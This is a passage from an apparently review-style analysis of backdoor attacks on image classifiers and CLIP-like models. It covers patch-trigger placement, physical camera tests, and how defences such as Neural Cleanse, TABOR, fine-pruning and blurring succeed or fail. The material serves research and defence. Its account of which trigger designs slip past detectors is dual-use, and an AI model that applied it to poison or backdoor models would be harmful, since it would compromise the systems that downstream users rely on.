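The experiment can't show how much of the improvement comes from varied position. Enlarging a face photograph by 20% around its centre makes the patch larger and also moves it, so a patch 60 pixels from the centre ends up 72 pixels away. Training with shifts alone, then with changes of size or brightness alone, would separate these effects.

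Li and colleagues ran a simpler camera test of their attack that trains on randomly transformed poisoned images, which had worked in digital experiments. They printed CIFAR-10 pictures containing the patch and photographed the prints from near and far. The network trained on transformed images assigned all the photographs to the target class, while the attack with the ordinary fixed patch failed.

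They say only that they picked "some" attacked samples, and they give neither a count nor a success rate for the fixed patch. The result agrees with the much clearer one from Xue and colleagues but adds little evidence. The test also favoured the transformed attack, because the patch couldn't move relative to the printed picture, and stepping back makes the print smaller in the frame, much like the shrinking and padding used in training.

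### Physical tests from 2025 and 2026

In the most detailed recent test, *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) painted a heart on traffic signs in fluorescent ink, which an attacker can make visible with an ultraviolet lamp. They attacked two object detectors and two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and tested them on 104 photographs of signs taken from 5 metres away. The ASR ranged from 94% to 100%, depending on the model, the dataset and the attacker's goal.

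During training, the heart was always centred a quarter of the way down the sign. Its size depended on the sign's size and shape. On a sign with a square outline, the heart's box was one-sixth of the sign's width, or 10 cm on the 60 cm test signs. Moving the heart to the middle of the sign raised the ASR by 0.91 points on average. One photograph in 104 is 0.96 points, so this is no evidence that the middle is better. Success rates were also already near 100%, which left little room for a difference. Distance had a clearer effect, with the ASR falling markedly beyond 20 metres. Yuan and colleagues point out that the signs themselves are too small to recognise reliably at that range.

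Other recent tests also concern models that find objects in a scene or match images with text:

- *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the spatial relation between objects as its trigger. In four of its six test videos, two detectors had success rates near 100%, and more extreme angles and distances in the other two lowered them by only 5%. Frames from the same video resemble one another, so six videos are a smaller sample than the number of frames suggests.
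- *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks* offers a much larger collection, about 11,800 images and video frames with T-shirts and hats as triggers. Its backdoor makes a detector overlook a person near the trigger.
- *BadCLIP++* tests printed stickers, including patches that resemble QR codes, on more than ten kinds of object such as fruit and food packages. The photographs, taken with two phones, include bent and partly hidden stickers.
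- *DETOUR* uses a mug and adds pictures of it from several viewpoints to the training images, at many locations and sizes.

These attacks suggest that a camera is no longer much of an obstacle to an attacker who prepares the trigger for it. They are weaker evidence about placement, because location usually changes together with size, viewpoint or the kind of trigger. An experimenter could isolate the effect of placement by using the same printed patch with two networks, one trained with the patch at a fixed place on the sign and the other with the patch at varying places. Photographing the same signs with the patch at the fixed place and at new ones would show whether its position on the sign matters once the detector has found the sign.

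### Attacks on deployed systems

One search of research preprints and one general web search found only research tests of patch triggers, and no documented case of one being used against a deployed image classifier. The searches did not cover news archives or incident databases, so a documented case may exist. An attack could also go unrecorded, because a misread sign may look like an ordinary error.

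People have also poisoned working systems without using a trigger. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of data poisoning, describes extremists who manipulated Google's image search by uploading pictures of portable ovens falsely labelled as "Jewish baby strollers".

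## What defences show about placement

Someone who downloads a trained classifier doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, what the patch would look like or where it would have to be placed. Every defence therefore assumes something about the trigger. Some defences work only if the trigger stays in one place, and others only if it activates the backdoor from anywhere in the image, so whether a defence succeeds is also evidence of what the network has learned.

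### Flipping and shrinking the test image

The defence that takes the least effort is to alter every image before classifying it. Li and colleagues proposed doing this by mirroring or shrinking the images, the same changes they made to the CIFAR-10 test images in their placement experiments. The defender needs neither training data nor access to the network's weights, so they can do this even with a model that runs on someone else's server.

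With a fixed corner patch, mirroring the image cut VGG-19's ASR from 100% to 1.1%, and shrinking it by four pixels cut ASR to 1.6%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.9% to 91.0% with mirroring and to 87.6% with shrinking. Mirroring reduces accuracy this little only when images mean the same in reverse, unlike a "turn left" sign, which becomes a "turn right" sign.

The change in the patch's position can't fully explain the low ASR after shrinking. One of the 25 possible positions of the shrunken image puts the patch back in the bottom-right corner. If all 25 are equally likely and only position mattered, the ASR would be at least 4%. It was 1.6% for VGG-19 and 1.5% for ResNet-34, so the shrunken patch must usually have failed even in that corner. Shrinking also makes a 3×3 patch about 2.6 pixels wide and blends its cells together. Mirroring gives better evidence about position because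 it keeps every pixel value, although it also reverses the pattern.

Mirroring the image did not weaken a clean-label attack with a symmetric trigger. The ASR was 95.6% before and 95.7% after, because the mirrored image still has the same trigger in the same places. Shrinking the image by four pixels lowered the ASR to 3.7%. Backdoors trained with triggers in varied positions survive both alterations.

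### What a fixed patch leaves in the training data

Fixed placement makes the patch easier to find for a defender who has the training set. Xiang and colleagues point out that when every poisoned image has the same pattern in the same place, a simple check of the pixel values could reveal the attack.

Khan and Abusaqer poisoned roughly 400 MNIST digits by placing a white square in a corner that is normally black, so counting the images with a white corner pixel would find all of them. If they had scattered the squares over the 676 possible positions, a given pixel away from the border would lie under a square in only about five images, and in the middle of the picture the digits' own strokes would hide those.

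### Reconstructing the trigger

Many users get only the finished network. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat a backdoor as a shortcut. In an untampered network, it usually takes many changed pixels to make arbitrary pictures count as one particular class, but a backdoor makes a few pixels enough. Their method looks for such a shortcut to every class:

1. Choose a class and treat it as the possible target.
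2. Search for a mask and a pattern that make the network output this class when a program stamps them on clean images. The mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the program can adjust them gradually, as it would adjust weights in training.
3. Keep the mask small by minimising the classification loss plus λ times the sum of the mask values. The program adjusts λ so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the images.
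4. Repeat this for every class and compare the mask sizes. A class with an unusually small mask is the suspected target.

The method uses an anomaly index to decide which masks are unusually small. Suppose five classes need masks of size 15, 70, 80, 85 and 100. The median is 80, the distances from it are 65, 10, 0, 5 and 20, and the median distance is 10. Multiplying that by 1.4826, a constant that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 14.8. The class with the smallest mask has an index of 65 / 14.8 = 4.4. Wang and colleagues flag small masks with an index above 2. In their main tests, all six backdoored networks scored above 3 and all the clean ones scored below 2.

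The search can put the mask anywhere. Four of the networks were trained with a white square that was always in the bottom-right corner, and in all four the reconstructed trigger appeared there. If a white square had worked equally well everywhere, the search could have ended anywhere, so a smaller change was probably enough in that corner than elsewhere.

A different research group made the other two networks, using triggers computed to activate particular units. One trigger was a square in the bottom-right corner and the other resembled a watermark. The reconstructed triggers appeared in other places and were much smaller than the originals. For the square, the mask size was 311 instead of 3,481. This is consistent with Pasquini and Böhme's finding that a computed square tolerated small shifts, but it doesn't show that the original triggers would work in the new places, because the reconstructed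 patterns are different.

Wang and colleagues also tried a checkerboard trigger on traffic signs and report, without giving figures, that detection and repair worked as expected. Large triggers were harder to detect. When the researchers enlarged a white square on 32×32 traffic signs beyond 14×14 pixels, its mask was no longer smaller than the masks for ordinary classes.

A faint checkerboard that covers the whole image is even harder for defences to handle. Yang and colleagues tested this kind of trigger against BTI-DBF, a newer reconstruction method designed to separate the trigger from the normal content of an image. The pattern it recovered did not shift the classifier's predictions towards any one class. They suspect that the method works only when the trigger and the content occupy different parts of the image.

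### Nine squares and three rounds of repair

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues tested placement by training a traffic-sign network with a white 4×4 square at nine positions (the four corners, the four edges and the centre). All nine triggers had the same target class, and the ASR was above 90% at every position.

To repair the network, the researchers stamped the reconstructed trigger on clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the network briefly on these images. One round of detection and repair found and removed only one of the nine triggers. After three rounds, the attack success rate was below 5% at all nine positions.

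The nine positions probably shared part of their detection, because the result lies between what one detector and nine separate detectors would produce. If a single detector had worked everywhere, the first repair should have disabled all nine squares, whereas with nine separate detectors and one removed per round, six would have remained after the third. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain the result, because fine-tuning on clean images without the reconstructed trigger left the ASR above 93% in the four networks with a single white square.

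This network ended in two fully connected layers, which can learn different weights for different positions. In a network with global average pooling, one repair might disable more of the squares.

### A preference for corners

A search for small masks can also return patterns that nobody planted. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, looked at such false alarms in traffic-sign networks. Many were very large or scattered across the image, and others covered the sign itself. TABOR extends the Neural Cleanse search with four penalties:

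- The size penalty counts against masks that cover a large area.
- The scatter penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values.
- The blocking penalty blanks out the masked area and checks whether the network still recognises the image. A mask over the sign will often fail this check, while one in a corner should pass.
- The relevance penalty checks whether the trigger alone, on an otherwise blank image, produces the target class. This helps to remove pixels that aren't really part of the trigger.

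TABOR's scatter penalty has the same form as the sum that a checkerboard maximises in the derivation by Yang and colleagues. TABOR penalises large values of this sum, but it computes the sum on the mask, which is solid for an opaque checkerboard patch. The alternating cells inside the patch therefore don't increase the penalty.

This penalty also happens to be lower for masks in corners. In the middle of an image, 12 pairs of neighbouring pixels cross the outline of a solid 3×3 mask, but only 6 do in a corner, so the corner mask's penalty is half as large.

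Guo and colleagues considered only triggers in corners, because a sticker in the middle is more likely to hide something that people need to see. Xiang and colleagues object that glasses on a face and a sticker on a stop sign are realistic triggers that don't lie at the image's edge. The camera tests support this objection. In the study by Wenger and colleagues, worn objects usually worked better on the face than away from it, so a search that favours corners could miss some of the strongest physical triggers.

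Guo and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse almost completely fails when the trigger's size, shape and location vary. In their main tests, the trigger varied from one network to the next, but each network had learned it at one exact position, so these tests do not show how the defence handles random placement.

### A small square in an arbitrary place

The detector by Xiang and colleagues instead relies on the backdoor working at almost any position, so the defender doesn't need to find the right one. Their butterfly experiment had shown that training on varied positions produces such a backdoor.

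The detector fixes a small square, in most tests in the top-left corner, and searches only for the pattern inside it. For every ordered pair of classes, it looks for the pattern that moves the most images from one class to the other and records the share that moved. It repeats this with several square sizes and averages the results. On CIFAR-10, 90 pairs and five widths, from 3 to 7 pixels, require 450 searches. In a clean network, a small square should rarely be able to move many images.

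The square can be smaller than the attacker's pattern because part of a pattern can often trigger the backdoor. When Xiang and colleagues cropped the butterfly pattern to 64% of its size, it still triggered the backdoor on 67.8% of the test images.

They tested the detector on nine backdoored networks and their clean counterparts, using five datasets. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated the two groups, and the highest-scoring pair of classes was always the attacker's. For the network trained on butterflies in varied positions, they also tried the square in the other three corners, and detection worked in each. The searches found effective patterns in all four corners, which supports their claim that the backdoor didn't depend on position.

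Xiang and colleagues report no test of the detector on a fixed-position backdoor, although they had trained a network with the butterfly only in the bottom-left corner. Their closest test used a pair of sunglasses, which they placed by hand on each face in training and testing. The detector found this backdoor with its square in the top-left corner of the image. But the test used only nine clean photographs per person, and with so few images it is easier to find a pattern that works on all of them by accident. The clean network's scores also rose quickly as the square grew, although a large gap remained.

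The detector could easily miss the fixed-corner butterfly, which worked on only 4.1% of images at random positions, so a square in the top-left corner might reveal nothing unusual. Searching several positions would help. In a 32×32 image, 36 positions of a 7×7 square, spaced five pixels apart, are enough to enclose any 3×3 patch. Searching all 36 positions for each of the 90 pairs of classes would take 3,240 searches, about seven times the original number.

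### The same defences against fixed and varied patches

Two defences, Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning, appear in both studies. Fine-pruning removes units that stay inactive on clean images and normally retrains the network a little afterwards.

| Defence | Patch fixed in a corner, tested by Li and colleagues | Patterns mostly at varied positions, tested by Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | ASR fell from 100% to 0.7% (VGG-19) and 0% (ResNet-34) | Ineffective on seven of nine networks |
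| Neural Cleanse | ASR fell from 100% to 0.6% (VGG-19) and 0.7% (ResNet-34) | Detected two of nine backdoors |

The attacks differed in more than placement, so these results don't show that both defences work only against fixed patches. Li and colleagues used a 3×3 black-and-grey square, whereas Xiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attacks used pictures of objects such as a butterfly or a rainbow. Xiang and colleagues also pruned only one layer, and each of their nine attacks targeted images from a single source class. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on all classes, which they give as a reason for its failures. They later trained three networks with triggers on all nine non-target classes, but report results for those networks only with their own detector.

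The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference is due to placement, but it is a reason to try other placements when a defence has been tested only on fixed corner patches. The defence's success may depend on the corner, as it clearly did for mirroring. Likewise, the success of the detector by Xiang and colleagues may depend on varied placement.

The two butterfly networks would make a good test for any defence, because they differ only in where the butterfly appeared during training. An evaluator should first check that both attacks work, placing the fixed butterfly in the corner where it appeared during training. Otherwise a defence could appear to remove a backdoor that failed only because the patch had moved.

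### Blurring a fine checkerboard

Some defences depend more on the trigger's pattern than on its position. Yang and colleagues blurred images covered with their faint checkerboard, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the 3×3 area around it.

In a checkerboard with one-pixel cells, the four direct neighbours of a light pixel are dark and the four diagonal ones are light. One of the stronger blurs they tested, with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, gives the centre a weight of about 0.204, each direct neighbour 0.124 and each diagonal neighbour 0.075. The share of the pattern that remains is

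0.204 − 4 × 0.124 + 4 × 0.075 = 0.008

Less than 1% of the checkerboard's contrast remains, so a trigger that changed each pixel by 10 brightness steps now changes it by less than a tenth of a step. By the same calculation, a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves about a third of the contrast.

The experimental results are largely consistent with this. Strong blurring reduced the ASR to near 0 on CIFAR-10 and to between 9.68% and 12.53% on the 100 ImageNet classes. Weak blurring hardly helped, leaving the ASR at 95.97% and 80.26% respectively, so a third of the pattern's original contrast was evidently enough for the network to recognise it.

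Coarser checkerboards resist blurring better because neighbouring pixels more often have the same brightness. With a coarser pattern, Yang and colleagues still got attack success rates above 50% on both datasets after strong blurring. They had also poisoned more images, so the improvement isn't due to cell size alone.

In another test, a defender who knew the exact pattern estimated how much of it each image contained and subtracted that amount. This lowered the ASR to 50.04% on CIFAR-10 and 53.30% on the ImageNet classes, but a stronger trigger at test time raised it again to 89.19% and 84.58%. Blurring worked better against the standard trigger, although it requires less knowledge.

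These results provide little evidence about opaque patches. Blurring a black-and-white patch removes the fine alternation but leaves a grey square, which the network may also respond to. Xiang and colleagues tested blurring on opaque objects by flagging any image whose predicted label changed. With an averaging filter, this flagged 87.4% of images with a butterfly trigger and 20.3% of clean images. With a tennis ball as the trigger in photographs of pets, it flagged clean images more often (12.0%) than triggered ones (4.0%).

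The butterfly result came from the network trained with the trigger in varied positions. The trigger worked almost anywhere in the image but usually failed after a slight blur, so a backdoor can be robust to changes in the trigger's position but not in its appearance.

### Defences for image–text models

Reconstruction is harder for models like CLIP because users can write any number of captions, so there is no fixed list of classes to check. For a face-recognition network with 1,283 people, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per person, or 5.2 hours in total, which they cut to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early. The birthday-cake search by Huang and colleagues was manageable because it started from one suspicious caption.

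Their main detector instead searches the training data for image–caption pairs whose vectors have unusually few close neighbours. The researchers don't give separate results for fixed and random placement. In the models trained by Carlini and Terzis, random placement made the vectors of triggered images more alike than fixed placement did once there were more than about 300 poisoned images. A detector that compares distances between vectors might therefore perform differently on the two kinds of attack.

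*DetectViT* tested its defence on BadCLIP, whose central patch fills exactly one token. If the defence looks for a single unusual token, it could do well on BadCLIP and still miss a randomly placed patch, which would usually overlap several tokens.

Repair methods should also be tested with both fixed and random placement. *CleanCLIP* fine-tunes a poisoned model on clean image–caption pairs, so the person repairing the model doesn't need to know where the patch was. But the backdoor may be harder to remove if the model has learned to recognise the patch anywhere in the image. One way to test this is to repair two models trained with the same number of poisoned images, one with the patch in a corner and the other with it in random positions.
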